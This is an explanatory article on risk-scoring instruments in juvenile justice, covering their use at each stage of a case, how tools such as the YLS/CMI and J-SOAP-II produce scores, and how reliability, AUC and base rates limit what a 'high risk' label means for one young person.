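# Risk-scoring tools in juvenile justice: how well they predict general and sexual reoffending, and why courts limit reliance on them

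## What the tools are for and where they are used

A risk-scoring tool in juvenile justice is a fixed list of items about a young person that an assessor rates by set rules. The ratings produce a score for the risk of reoffending, or a level such as low, moderate or high. Reoffending (recidivism) means a new offence after the one that led to the assessment. Researchers usually measure it by arrests, charges or convictions, so offences that police never learn about are not counted. Juvenile courts, probation services and clinicians use the tools to help decide how closely to supervise a young person, what treatment to offer and whether he or she can safely live at home.

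Most of the tools estimate the chance of any new offence or of a violent one, and fewer estimate the chance of another sexual offence. In *Risk Assessment in Juvenile Justice*, a guidebook for American courts and probation agencies, Vincent, Guy and Grisso (2012) warn against using a general tool to predict sexual reoffending, because different characteristics are associated with general and sexual reoffending. Many young people who have committed a sexual offence score low on the general tools. They also treat risk levels as relative, so "high risk" means that a young person resembles others who have typically reoffended and does not correspond to a fixed probability.

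### The path of a case

Juvenile justice procedure differs between countries and, in the United States, between states and often between neighbouring counties. Even who counts as a juvenile varies from place to place, according to the National Academies' *Current Practice in the Juvenile Justice System*. The *Case Flow Diagram* from OJJDP, the US Justice Department's office for juvenile justice, outlines the usual steps in an American case, with figures for 2019.

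A juvenile case begins with an arrest. The police either send the case on or divert it, which means keeping it out of formal court proceedings, often through an alternative programme. In 2019 they dealt with a quarter of youth arrests themselves and released the young person. Cases the police send on go to intake, where a probation officer or prosecutor checks the evidence and then dismisses the case, handles it informally or asks the court to act. Intake staff handled 46% of referred cases informally. Most of those were dismissed, and in the rest the young person agreed to conditions such as a curfew, drug counselling or repaying the victim.

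In diversion decisions, a risk estimate helps determine whether a young person can leave the system with little or no supervision, but it is rarely the main consideration. Robin, Jackson and Henderson (2023), in *Juvenile Probation Structure, Policy, and Practice in the United States*, surveyed state probation agencies and 152 local ones. Among the local agencies, 56% used risk or needs scores to decide who qualified for diversion, while 89% considered the charge and 84% the young person's record. Vincent and colleagues recommend only a brief checklist at this stage, because a full assessment takes too long for the number of cases and includes questions about drug use and past violence before any court has found that the young person did anything. They want legal protection for the answers, and they note that little research exists on validated tools at this stage.

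Some young people wait for their hearing in a locked detention facility. About one in four referred cases involved detention in 2019. A judge must review the decision to detain, generally within 24 hours. The relevant risks are that the young person will fail to appear in court or will offend in the days or weeks before the hearing. Different factors predict the two outcomes. In 2012, Vincent and colleagues knew of only one instrument, New York City's, that estimated them separately and had some validation research.

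Prosecutors can also ask the juvenile court to transfer a serious case to an adult criminal court. The argument is usually about whether the juvenile system can still treat the young person, and it may include a risk assessment. If the case stays in juvenile court, the court holds an adjudicatory hearing, the juvenile counterpart of a trial. Risk is irrelevant at that hearing because the court is deciding whether the young person committed the act, and a prediction of future behavior is not evidence of that.

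Risk estimates matter most at disposition, the juvenile court's equivalent of sentencing. Probation staff investigate the young person's circumstances and write a report, the parties make their recommendations, and the judge chooses the disposition. In 2019, the most severe measure was formal probation in 65% of adjudicated cases and placement in a residential facility in 27%. Nearly all the agencies in the survey by Robin and colleagues said probation officers routinely recommend a disposition, and 90% of the local agencies said a risk assessment informs the recommendation. About as many mentioned conversations with the young person, the parents and the school, so the judge receives the score as one item in a larger file.

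After disposition, the same assessment helps agencies choose treatment and set the level of supervision, which 64% of local agencies based at least partly on it. Most agencies (84% of the local ones) repeat the assessment during probation. For a young person in a residential facility, staff or a judge must eventually decide on release and on the terms of aftercare, the juvenile form of parole. Behaviour inside a locked building is a poor guide to behaviour outside it. For this reason, the user guide for the START:AV, an instrument used in Dutch secure youth care, tells assessors to rate residents as though they were about to go home, according to *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV in a Dutch Secure Youth Care Sample*.

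### What goes into an estimate

Most items on these tools are risk factors, features that go with a higher chance of reoffending. Static factors cannot improve. A first offence at the age of ten stays on the record, and a history of violence can only get longer. Dynamic factors, such as drug use, delinquent friends, inconsistent discipline at home and failure at school, can change through treatment or as the young person grows up. If a tool contains only static items, a young person who scores high will go on scoring high, whatever they do afterwards.

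Researchers also call a dynamic factor that contributes to offending a "criminogenic need." Vincent and colleagues point out that a factor that matters across a group may be irrelevant in a given case. For example, treating drug use should lower the risk of theft for a girl who steals to pay for drugs, but it may not change that risk for a girl who uses drugs and breaks no other law. Low self-esteem and depression may call for help, but the guidebook recommends leaving them out of the risk total because they do not predict reoffending. Risk factors also accumulate, so truancy alone is weak evidence of risk in a young person who has no other difficulties.

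A protective factor is a feature of a young person's life that is linked to less reoffending, such as a strong bond with an adult. Dickens and O'Shea (2017), in *Protective Factors in Risk Assessment Schemes for Adolescents in Mental Health*, describe two views of what qualifies. Some researchers see a protective factor as just the absence or reverse of a risk, so that doing well at school protects because doing badly is a risk. Others see it as something separate that promotes good behaviour directly or reduces the effect of the risks. Vincent and colleagues lean towards the second view and apply a fairly strict standard. They would count a supportive grandparent who sets a good example and spends time with the child every week, but not one who is merely present in the child's life.

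### Three methods of assessment

Unaided judgement is an opinion about risk that a professional forms without a structured tool. It is quick and can take in anything about the person. It need not be haphazard, since many clinicians follow a routine, but the routine varies between clinicians and, according to *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, perhaps even between two patients of the same clinician.

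With an actuarial tool, the assessor rates the items, a formula adds them up, and the total alone sets the risk level. An item's value depends on how strongly it is statistically linked to later offending, even if no one can explain the link. According to *A Compendium of Risk and Needs Tools for Assessing Male Youths At-Risk* (Jung and Thomas, 2022), fixed scoring rules leave less room for personal bias, and developers can tie each total to an observed rate of reoffending. But the formula ignores anything not on the list of items. If the tool has no item for threats, a young person who has just made a credible threat gets no extra points.

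Structured professional judgement is a compromise between actuarial scoring and unstructured judgement. The assessor rates a fixed list of items, as with an actuarial tool, but then decides the risk level without a formula and may give weight to circumstances the list omits. This reintroduces some subjectivity. It also means that a "high" rating has no predetermined reoffending rate.

The boundary between actuarial and structured professional judgement tools is less clear in practice than the definitions suggest. Some actuarial tools permit an override, in which the assessor replaces the risk level given by the score with another. The Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (YLS/CMI), one of the most widely used instruments, allows this. Vincent and colleagues class it as actuarial, while Dickens and O’Shea list it among the structured professional judgement tools.

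### How the tools spread

Adding up risk factors began with adults. Dickens and O'Shea trace the method to Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 gave American parolees one point for each of 21 characteristics they had and classed those above a set total as high risk. In a sample of 3,000 parolees, 76% of the high-risk group reoffended within five years. In 1950 Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck applied a similar method to 500 delinquent boys and a matched comparison group, weighting each factor by how sharply it separated the two groups. Serious misbehaviour at school, present in 96% of the delinquents and 17% of the others, counted for much more than a broken home, which was present in 60% of the delinquents and 34% of the others.

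Unaided opinion nevertheless remained the usual practice for decades. The psychologist Paul Meehl began the long dispute over whether clinicians or formulas predict better, and argued that formulas do. *The development and validation of the Youth Actuarial Care Needs Assessment Tool* reports that later studies mostly found the actuarial method equal to or better than clinical opinion. Critics replied that the tools were rigid and insensitive to change, and structured professional judgement grew out of that criticism. Its first instrument, the HCR-20 of 1997, assessed the risk of violence among people with mental disorders, and versions for adolescents followed.

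Tools for adolescents who had committed sexual offences appeared in the early 2000s. The two best known are the ERASOR (2001) and the J-SOAP-II (2003). A survey of treatment programmes cited by Jung and Thomas found that by 2009 the J-SOAP-II was the more common choice in the United States and the ERASOR in Canada. New Jersey adapted its Juvenile Risk Assessment Scale from a scale for adults after the state's Supreme Court called for a juvenile instrument to guide community notification, the practice of informing the public about people with sexual offences on their record.

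In a 2002 federal act, Congress encouraged giving states expert help to design and use risk assessments to determine "appropriate sanctions for delinquent behavior". In 2014 a national scan, Juvenile Justice GPS's *Statewide Risk Assessment in Juvenile Probation*, found that 33 states had a single tool for juvenile probation. In eight more, the tool depended on the region or on which level of government ran probation, and nine left the choice to local agencies. More than 20 tools were in statewide use, and about half of the 33 states had written their own or altered someone else's. The scan covered state policy and did not check whether every county routinely used the tool its state had adopted. In the later survey by Robin and colleagues, 54% of state agencies required a standardised tool for processing juvenile cases and another 15% recommended one.

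### Matching services to risk

Much of this adoption rests on the risk-need-responsivity model, a theory of how to use the results. The model was developed in Canada in the 1980s and first formally stated in 1990, according to Public Safety Canada's *Risk-need-responsivity model for offender assessment and rehabilitation* (2007). Under the risk principle, agencies give the most intensive supervision and services to the people most likely to reoffend, and do little with the rest. The need principle directs treatment at the changeable factors that contribute to offending. The responsivity principle concerns how treatment is delivered. For example, a therapy that depends on worksheets will not work for a boy who cannot read unless someone helps him.

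The model's supporters favour leaving low-risk young people alone because it saves money and, more importantly, because intervention can make their behaviour worse. St. John, Murphy and Liberman (2020) note this effect in their summary of the research in *Recommendations for Addressing Racial Bias in Risk and Needs Assessment*. One likely reason is the peers that intervention brings them into contact with. Vincent and colleagues describe a 20-year study of low-income youths in Montreal, in which those who had been on probation were 14 times as likely to be arrested as adults as similar youths with no juvenile justice intervention. Part of that gap probably reflects which youths the courts selected, even though the comparison group had behaved similarly, but the finding still counts against supervising everyone as a precaution.

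The guidebook cites a study of young people on probation as evidence for the need principle. Among those whose services matched their assessed needs, 25% reoffended, compared with 75% of those whose services did not match. The study was not a randomised trial, and the young people who received well-matched services may have differed in other ways, such as having families who got them to appointments. The result is consistent with the model, but these possible differences make the size of the effect harder to trust.

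Vincent and colleagues hold that many high-risk young people can live safely in the community with enough supervision, so a high score is not by itself a reason for custody. They also include a principle of professional discretion, under which staff plan a case using informed judgement rather than scores alone.

This caution matters especially with adolescents, who change so quickly that a rating made at 16 may no longer hold at 17. Most also stop offending by early adulthood, and only about 8 to 10% of boys who offend in their youth go on to offend chronically as adults. In *Review of Evidence-Based and Promising Risk/Needs Assessment Tools for Juvenile Justice*, Vincent, Terry and Maney (2009) therefore consider a high rate of false positives inevitable when assessors try to identify future chronic and violent offenders. A false positive is a young person whom the assessment marks as dangerous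 but who does not go on to offend in that way. If a court orders confinement or long treatment because of the score, some of the young people affected would not have offended again, and nobody can tell at the hearing which ones.

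## How a young person's file becomes a risk score

A probation officer or clinician usually spends an hour or two producing the score that a judge sees at a disposition hearing. The assessor gathers information, rates the tool's items, and adds up the ratings or weighs them.

### Gathering the information

Most assessments combine the case file with an interview. To complete the YLS/CMI, a probation officer interviews the young person, reads the file and checks the account with other people. Some users said that at intake they could not always get information from anyone but the young person. One officer told Vincent and colleagues, for their 2009 review, that the assessment takes about an hour and a half with practice. The SAVRY (Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth) requires staff to interview the young person and read the records, and sometimes to interview the parents. It adds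 about 20 minutes if staff are already writing a social history, but takes at least 90 minutes if nobody has yet done the interview and file review.

The tools for sexual reoffending differ in what information an assessor may use. The JSORRAT-II manual, *Scoring Guidelines for the Juvenile Sexual Offense Recidivism Risk Assessment Tool-II* (Epperson, Ralston and colleagues, 2009), restricts assessors to official documents in the case file. In *Juvenile Sex Offender Assessment Protocol-II (J-SOAP-II) Manual*, Prentky and Righthand (2003) want assessors to use as many sources as possible, including what the boy says about himself. Ideally, they would have two clinicians score him separately and then settle their differences, but they concede that this is often not feasible.

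### Adding up to a level

The YLS/CMI scores a young person by adding up marks on 42 items in eight areas: prior and current offences (five items), family (six), education and employment (seven), peers (four), substance abuse (five), leisure (three), personality and behaviour (seven), and attitudes (five). The assessor marks each item that applies, and the total places the young person at low, moderate, high or very high risk. Since every mark counts the same, areas with more items have more influence, and education and employment can add more than twice as many points as leisure.

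Each area also has its own level. The developers derived these levels from a sample of 12,798 young offenders aged 12 to 18, according to EPIC's *YLS CMI User Manual* (2021), a copy of the manual released under public records law. The assessor can mark any area except past offences as a strength. Strengths help plan the case but do not reduce the score, so a girl who loves school gets the same total as one who attends without trouble.

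In the last step, the assessor can override the risk level that the score indicates. According to the publisher's description, MHS's *YLS/CMI*, the assessor first notes other circumstances that might matter to the disposition or to treatment, then estimates the risk level from everything known about the young person. The total score does not change, so an officer who has just learned of a credible threat could record the risk level as high despite a moderate score.

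Washington State's assessment, the WSJCA, and two commercial versions of it, the PACT and the YASI, work in two stages. Staff first complete a pre-screen, which in the WSJCA has 27 items and takes about 45 minutes. It yields one score for criminal history and one for social history, which together set a risk level of low, moderate or high. Only young people at moderate or high risk go on to the full assessment, which has 132 items and takes one to three hours. The pre-screen form from WSIPP, the state's public policy institute, allows up to 31 points for criminal history and adds one point for being male. Software totals the YASI score, and Vincent and colleagues found no manual with its scoring rules, so they could not say how its items produce a score.

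The JSORRAT-II is also actuarial, but it contains only static items. It is for boys aged 12 to 17 whom a court has found guilty of a sexual offence. Seven of its 12 items concern sexual offending:

- the number of court findings of guilt
- the number of victims
- the time between the first charge and the latest
- any offence under court supervision
- any offence in a public place
- deception or grooming of a victim
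- earlier treatment, and whether the boy failed it

The other five cover sexual abuse and physical abuse the boy has suffered, special education, school discipline, and earlier non-sexual offences. Each item has a maximum of one, two or three points. Jung and Thomas give the range as 0 to 20, although the maximums in the manual add up to 21. The manual has no cut-offs, so an assessor who follows it gets a score but no risk level.

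### Leaving the level to the assessor

An assessor using the SAVRY rates 24 risk items as low, moderate or high. The items cover the young person's history (past violence, childhood maltreatment), social setting (delinquent friends, lack of support) and individual traits (anger, impulsivity). Six more items record protective factors, such as strong social support and commitment to school, and the assessor can add others relevant to the case. The assessor then judges the overall risk of violence to be low, moderate or high, and some states ask for a second rating for non-violent reoffending. Researchers often convert the ratings into numbers and add them up, but assessors don't use that total in normal practice.

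The ERASOR has 25 items in five groups: sexual interests and attitudes, past sexual assaults, psychosocial functioning, family and environment, and treatment. The assessor codes each item as present, possibly present, not present or unknown, then judges the short-term risk of another sexual offence without using cut-offs. Its developer, James Worling, later produced the PROFESOR, which has 20 items, all dynamic. The assessor rates each as protective, neutral or a risk, and places the young person in one of five categories from "predominantly protective" to "predominantly risk". Jung and Thomas note that the PROFESOR is a guide to treatment, not a prediction of reoffending.

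The J-SOAP-II looks more like an actuarial tool because it produces a total. It has 28 items in four scales, with each item scored 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 56. The two static scales are sexual drive and preoccupation (eight items) and impulsive, antisocial behaviour (eight). The two dynamic scales are intervention, which covers matters such as remorse and motivation to change (seven), and community stability (five). Assessors report each result as a share of the possible points, so 8 out of 16 becomes 50%, which is easily mistaken for a 50% chance of reoffending.

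Prentky and Righthand say that the J-SOAP-II is not an actuarial scale. When they built the first version, they could follow 75 boys for a year, and only three committed another sexual offence, far too few to work out which items deserve more weight or where "high risk" should begin. Every item therefore counts equally, and the clinician has to decide what the total means. The clinician must not change an item's score because the total seems wrong for the boy, but may explain in the report why the conclusion is higher or lower than the score alone would indicate.

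### One invented case, scored twice

Owen is a fictional 15-year-old. A court has found him guilty of one sexual offence, which involved physical contact with his eight-year-old cousin at the cousin's home. He has no other court record, no child protection record and no history of special education. His school gave him a few detentions in seventh grade for skipping class and suspended him for a fight at the start of ninth grade, a year ago. His mother is supportive. He has lived with her since his parents separated when he was 12, and they have moved twice in the past six months because she lost her job. He has a few friends, none of them delinquent.

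In an interview after the hearing, Owen admits the offence but says his cousin started it. He says he is sorry, but he seems to regret mostly the trouble it has caused. He cannot explain what led to it, and his only reason for accepting treatment is to stay out of custody. He also discloses an unreported offence against the cousin's younger brother, ten months before the one that brought him to court. Both times he waited until the adults had gone out. His aunt thinks the court overreacted and expects him to keep babysitting.

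Owen scores one point on the JSORRAT-II, for school discipline in two periods of his schooling, and zero on every other item. Epperson and colleagues count victims only in charged offences, so neither the younger brother nor the babysitting affects the score. The manual sets no risk levels, but an agency that divided the scores into levels would almost certainly put a score of 1 in the lowest.

The J-SOAP-II gives a fuller picture, because Prentky and Righthand tell clinicians to use credible disclosures as well as charges.

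| J-SOAP-II scale | Where Owen's points come from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual drive and preoccupation | Two known victims (1); both are young boys (2); offences more than six months apart (2); some planning (1) | 6 of 16 |
| Impulsive, antisocial behaviour | Isolated trouble at school before ninth grade (1); one charge before age 16 (1) | 2 of 16 |
| Intervention | No motivation of his own to change (2); poor grasp of his risks (2); partial responsibility, empathy, remorse, distorted beliefs and peer relationships (1 each) | 9 of 14 |
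| Community stability | Unsettled living situation (1); limited support (1) | 2 of 10 |
| Total | | 19 of 56 |

Owen's total of 19 is unremarkable. *Factor Structure of the J-SOAP-II Among Black and White Male Youth* (Thorne and Fix, 2020) reports average totals of about 21 for white boys and 23 for Black boys among 909 boys confined for sexual offences in one south-eastern American state. Yet a clinician could reasonably judge Owen's risk to be high, because he has admitted an offence that nobody knew about and may soon be alone again with both victims. No item covers the babysitting plan, but the clinician can report it as an aggravating circumstance. Another clinician might rate the risk "moderate", or "high unless the aunt changes her mind".

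So Owen is at the bottom of the actuarial range but, in one defensible professional opinion, at high risk. The clinician's opinion is not necessarily the better prediction. Nearly half of Owen's J-SOAP-II points come from the intervention scale, which includes empathy and acceptance of responsibility. *The Assessment of Risk for Sexual Reoffense in Juveniles* (Rich, 2015) reproduces a classification of risk factors in which low empathy for victims and denial of the offence are "unlikely" to predict sexual reoffending. Rich adds that nobody has replicated it.

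A JSORRAT-II score can also rise without any new offence, even though its scoring rules are fixed. Suppose prosecutors charge Owen with the earlier offence two months after the first charge, and the court finds him guilty of that too. He gets one more point for a second finding of guilt, one for a second victim and one for the interval between charge dates, which raises his total from 1 to 4.

### How far raters agree

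If two assessors give the same young person very different scores, at least one score is wrong. Researchers measure agreement by having two people rate the same cases and calculating an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when the ratings match perfectly and close to 0 when they barely correspond. Vincent and colleagues set .70 as the minimum for a usable tool and prefer ICCs above .90.

| Tool | ICC | Reported by |
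|---|---|---|
| YLS/CMI, total | .75 and .90 in separate studies | Vincent and colleagues |
| YLS/CMI 2.0 | .95 | Jung and Thomas |
| SAVRY, items added up | .81 and .83; .97 | Vincent and colleagues; Jung and Thomas |
| SAVRY, judged level | .77 and .72; .88 | Vincent and colleagues; Jung and Thomas |
| JSORRAT-II | .89 | Jung and Thomas |
| J-SOAP-II | .71 to .95 across studies | Thorne and Fix |
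| ERASOR | .88 | Jung and Thomas |

All of these figures reach the minimum, and several are high. In all three SAVRY studies, raters agreed less on the judged risk level than on the sum of the items. This is expected, since judging the level takes an extra decision, but courts and probation staff normally see the level and not the sum. Agreement can also be weaker in one area of a tool than in the others. When researchers compared probation officers' YLS/CMI ratings with those of other professionals, agreement ranged from .71 to .85 for most areas but was only .61 for peer relations.

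These figures probably overstate agreement in everyday practice. In the first J-SOAP study, two clinicians worked entirely from the same documents and test results. They scored them similarly, with an average agreement of .83, but the study did not test whether two interviewers would have got the same account from a boy. Vincent and colleagues also caution that agreement in the field depends on how well an agency trains its staff. For the 909 boys in the study by Thorne and Fix, graduate clinicians scored the J-SOAP-II as part of planning treatment, and nobody calculated agreement. As of 2009, no agreement figures existed for the WSJCA, the PACT or the YASI.

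A score can be wrong even when every assessor agrees on it. Any careful assessor who follows the JSORRAT-II rules will give Owen 1 point, because they will all leave out the same victim.

### Where error enters

Missing information usually lowers a score. On the JSORRAT-II, an item that the assessor lacks the data to score counts as zero. Prentky and Righthand likewise have clinicians lean towards the lower rating when the evidence is thin, and note in the report that the result may be an underestimate. This keeps a boy from being given points that the evidence doesn't support. But a reader who sees only a low total cannot tell whether the boy has few risk factors or the file has little information.

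Some items require an assessor to guess at what a young person feels or intended. To score empathy on the J-SOAP-II, the clinician has to judge whether a boy feels the empathy he expresses, holds it only intellectually, or expresses it "to look good". On the JSORRAT-II, play before an offence counts as grooming only if the boy used it to gain access to the victim or to win compliance, and his intent may not be clear from the file. Even Owen's missed classes are open to interpretation, since an assessor who regarded them as habitual truancy would add a point for antisocial behaviour.

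Developers reduce this problem with precise rules, and the Pennsylvania Juvenile Court Judges' Commission's *YLS Ratings Guide* (2023) directs staff to consult the definitions every time. Precise rules can still produce odd results. When a record says that a boy was abused "several" times, Epperson and colleagues have the assessor count four incidents, one fewer than a second point requires. They also treat every part of a treatment facility, including the boy's own bedroom, as a public place, so an offence there can add a point that the same act in a bedroom at home would not.

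Other items measure a family's circumstances or the attention of officials as much as the young person's conduct. Clinicians scoring the living-situation item on the J-SOAP-II consider unemployment, number of moves, family size and whether the home is near a bar. Owen gets his point on that item because his mother lost her job. The SAVRY's item for community disorganisation describes a neighbourhood. The Washington pre-screen adds up to two points for warrants after missed court dates, and Queensland Youth Justice's *Prior and Current Offences/Orders/Interventions* lists missed court dates and warrants among the typical features of a young person who scores high on that area of the YLS/CMI. A boy may miss a hearing out of defiance or because nobody could drive him to court. Such items may still predict a later arrest. But if police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the young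 people there are likely to have both more recorded history and more recorded reoffending, and the items will seem to predict reoffending better than they do.

The items on abuse that a boy has suffered are especially awkward. Under the JSORRAT-II rules, a boy with official records of at least five incidents of sexual abuse and five of physical abuse gets four points for them, while four findings of guilt for sexual offences add only three on the item that counts them. A boy who suffered the same abuse gets no points if there is no official record of it and the abuser has not admitted it. The classification that Rich reproduces also lists a history of sexual victimisation among the "unlikely" predictors of sexual reoffending.

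New Jersey's Juvenile Risk Assessment Scale has 14 items that add up to a maximum of 28 points. Scores of 0 to 9 are low risk, 10 to 19 medium and 20 to 28 high. One disputed point can therefore move a boy from low to medium, where he gets the same label as a boy who scored 19. Some of the points do not concern the likelihood of reoffending. In its manual for the scale, the State of New Jersey explains that the degree of contact and the age of the victim relate to how serious a new offence would be. A high total can mean that another offence is likely, that it would be serious, or a combination of the two.

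Agencies have some control over the boundaries between risk levels. Under *Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (2022), a policy of Nevada's child and family services agency, staff choose a residential programme using the "custodial norms" for the YLS/CMI, which compare a young person with others in custody. A total score that is high among young people on probation may be typical among those in custody. Agencies can also change how items are rated. Questions about "current" drug use or leisure make little sense for someone in a locked building, and a YLS/CMI trainer advised agencies to adapt the criteria in their own policies. The same answers can therefore lead to different risk levels in different places.

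Finally, scores go out of date. JSORRAT-II assessments expire when the boy turns 18, and Prentky and Righthand recommend rescoring the J-SOAP-II at least every six months, or sooner if his life changes. *Changes in J-SOAP-II and SAVRY Scores*, by Viljoen, Gray and colleagues, compared scores at admission and discharge for 163 adolescents in a residential treatment programme for sexual offending. Half of them showed a reliable fall (one too large to be explained by measurement error) on the J-SOAP-II's dynamic items, and a third did on the SAVRY's.

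## What accuracy figures say about a group and about one young person

Two assessors can agree perfectly on a score that is unrelated to later offending, so researchers test whether the score predicts reoffending in a validation study. They obtain a score for everyone in a group of young people and record who later commits a new offence. The score has some predictive value if young people with high scores reoffend more often than those with low scores.

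### How a validation study works

In a prospective study, assessors score young people as their cases arrive, and researchers then follow them. The study of the START:AV in Dutch secure youth care was prospective. When ordinary staff do the scoring, the results show how the tool performs as agencies use it. But the results take a long time to arrive, and the score may affect the outcome. If a high score gets a boy into good treatment and he stays out of trouble, his score counts as a mistake. Closer supervision can have the opposite effect, because an officer who sees a boy every week is more likely to find out about a new offence.

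Researchers can avoid waiting years for outcomes by scoring old files. Research assistants score each young person on what the file contained at the time, then look up later arrests, charges or convictions. Viljoen, Mordell and Beneteau (2012), in *Prediction of Adolescent Sexual Reoffending*, call this a "pseudo-prospective" design. Nearly all of the 33 studies they collected used it, with average follow-ups of between one and ten years. If nobody scored the young people at the time, the scores cannot have changed how anyone treated them. However, remorse and motivation are hard to judge from a police report, and a rater who knows that a boy was later arrested may see warning signs that another rater would pass over. Careful researchers therefore don't tell raters the outcome.

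In either design, the reoffending rate depends on whom and what researchers decide to count. Matz and Martinez (2019), in *Juvenile Risk Assessment*, tested the YASI on old probation records from North Dakota. They drew 500 cases at random but could use only 139 for their main analysis. Of the cases they excluded, 239 involved young people who were still under supervision or had finished it less than three years earlier, and 97 had no retrievable record of reoffending. They counted only offences committed after supervision ended, which left out new offences that 47 of the young people committed during it. Within three years, 74 of the 139 (53%) had reoffended. For 31 of those 74, the most serious new offence was in the court's "unruly" category, which includes truancy, breaking curfew and under-age drinking. Without that category, the rate would have been about 31%.

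### How well a score ranks people

The most common measure of accuracy is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(reoffender scored higher) + ½ × P(both scored the same)

Suppose two reoffenders scored 12 and 20, and three non-reoffenders scored 5, 12 and 15. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives six pairs. The reoffender scored higher in four, lower in one and the same in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Matz and Martinez follow a convention that treats values from 0.56 to 0.63 as small, 0.64 to 0.70 as moderate, and 0.71 or more as large.

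An AUC of 0.67 means that if one young person who reoffended and one who did not are picked at random, there is a 67% chance that the tool scored the one who reoffended higher. It does not mean that the tool is right about 67% of young people, and no judge has to choose between two such people. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged.

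Researchers also report the correlation (r) between scores and reoffending, which is 0 when the two have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they match perfectly. Correlations are harder to compare between studies because they shrink when few people reoffend. If scores are equally spread among reoffenders and non-reoffenders, then

r = d ÷ √(d² + 1 ÷ (b × (1 − b)))

Here d is the gap, in standard deviations, between the average scores of young people who reoffend and those who don't, and b is the base rate, the share of all those assessed who reoffend within a stated period. An AUC of about 0.67 corresponds to a d of about 0.64 if the scores follow a normal distribution. With that d, the correlation is 0.30 when half of the young people reoffend, 0.20 when one in nine does, and 0.11 when 3% do, although the tool separates the two groups equally well in all three cases. Partly for this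 reason, Viljoen and colleagues ran their whole analysis twice, once with correlations and once with AUCs.

Accuracy also tends to look better in the sample that developers used to build a tool. They choose items that separated reoffenders from the others in that sample, but some of that separation is due to chance and will not recur in other groups. *Development and Validation of the Juvenile Sexual Offense Recidivism Risk Assessment Tool-II* reports an AUC of 0.89 for the 636 juveniles whose files were used to build the JSORRAT-II, all of whom had offended sexually in Utah between 1990 and 1992. *Validation of the Juvenile Sexual Offense Recidivism Risk Assessment Tool--II* reports an AUC of 0.64 for 566 juveniles who had entered Utah's system in 1996 or 1997. Careless scoring does not explain the drop, since the raters in the second study agreed almost perfectly (an ICC of .96).

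The second figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.71, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. When few people reoffend, the interval can be so wide that the AUC means very little. Prentky and Righthand describe a follow-up of 54 boys over 10 to 12 years in which the sexual drive scale of an earlier version of the J-SOAP had an AUC of 0.79. Only six of the boys had committed another sexual offence, so a standard formula for the margin of error gives an interval from about 0.57 to 1. The scale's accuracy could therefore have been anywhere from slightly better than chance to nearly perfect.

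### Where "high risk" begins

A court often receives a label instead of a bare score, which means that someone has chosen a cut-off. Two measures describe how well a cut-off works:

Sensitivity = reoffenders labelled high risk ÷ all reoffenders

Specificity = non-reoffenders not labelled high risk ÷ all non-reoffenders

Lowering the cut-off identifies more of the young people who will reoffend, but also wrongly labels more of those who will not. Raising it has the opposite effects. The "curve" in the AUC's name shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled at every possible cut-off.

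A tool with no cut-off score, such as the J-SOAP-II, has no sensitivity or specificity until someone chooses a cut-off. Prentky and Righthand, who developed the tool, list "inappropriate characterization of risk" among its users' common mistakes in a later chapter, *Juvenile Sex Offender Assessment Protocol-II (J-SOAP-II)*.

### What the label means when few people reoffend

Sensitivity is the share of reoffenders who had been labelled high risk. A judge knows a young person's label but not whether they will reoffend, so the relevant figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of those labelled high risk who do reoffend.

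It follows from sensitivity, specificity and the base rate. In a group of N people with base rate b, b × N reoffend, and sensitivity × b × N of them have the label. Another (1 − b) × N do not reoffend, and (1 − specificity) × (1 − b) × N of those have it too. Dividing the correctly labelled by everyone labelled, N cancels out:

PPV = (sensitivity × b) ÷ (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

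The table applies a hypothetical tool with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.65 to 1,000 young people at three base rates. Those values correspond to an AUC of about 0.67 if scores are normally distributed with equal spread among young people who reoffend and those who don't. The first two base rates, 49.4% and 10.9%, are the average rates of general and sexual reoffending in the studies that Viljoen and colleagues collected. The third, 3%, is close to the 2.75% rate of sexual reoffending that *From Adolescence to Adulthood* (Carpentier, Jouvet and colleagues, 2026) cites for studies from 2000 to 2015.

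| Base rate | Reoffenders per 1,000 | Labelled high risk | Of these, reoffend | Not labelled high risk | Of these, reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4% | 494 | 473 | 296 (63%) | 527 | 198 (38%) |
| 10.9% | 109 | 377 | 65 (17%) | 623 | 44 (7%) |
| 3% | 30 | 358 | 18 (5%) | 642 | 12 (2%) |

The tool and its AUC are the same in every row, but a "high risk" label is wrong more often when the base rate is lower. At the highest base rate, the label is right more than half the time. At 10.9%, it is wrong about five times out of six. At 3%, it is wrong 19 times out of 20, because the tool gives it to 340 young people who will not reoffend and 18 who will.

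The label multiplies the odds of reoffending by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which here is 0.60 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.7, whatever the base rate. For a labelled young person to be more likely than not to reoffend, the label would have to multiply the odds by more than 8 if the base rate is 10.9%, and by more than 32 if it is 3%.

A stricter cut-off helps only a little. If an agency raises it until 90% of non-reoffenders avoid the label, sensitivity falls to about 0.26, assuming the same distribution of scores. At a base rate of 10.9%, the tool then labels 117 of 1,000 young people instead of 377, and 28 of those 117 (24%) reoffend. It now misses 81 of the 109 reoffenders.

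The bottom row also shows that a "low risk" label adds little information when almost nobody reoffends. Of the 642 young people without the high-risk label, 98% do not reoffend, but neither do 97% of the whole group. The 642 also include 12 of the 30 reoffenders. At a base rate of 49.4%, the lower label changes the estimated risk of reoffending more, from 49% to 38%, though few courts would regard 38% as low.

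For the same reason, the overall share of correct predictions is a poor guide. At a base rate of 3%, this tool sorts about 65% of young people correctly. Someone who called them all low risk would be correct 97% of the time but would identify no reoffenders.

### Whether the figures hold in another place

Some tools come with a predicted reoffending rate for each score or level. Calibration is how closely those rates match the ones researchers later observe. A tool can rank people reasonably well and still be badly calibrated.

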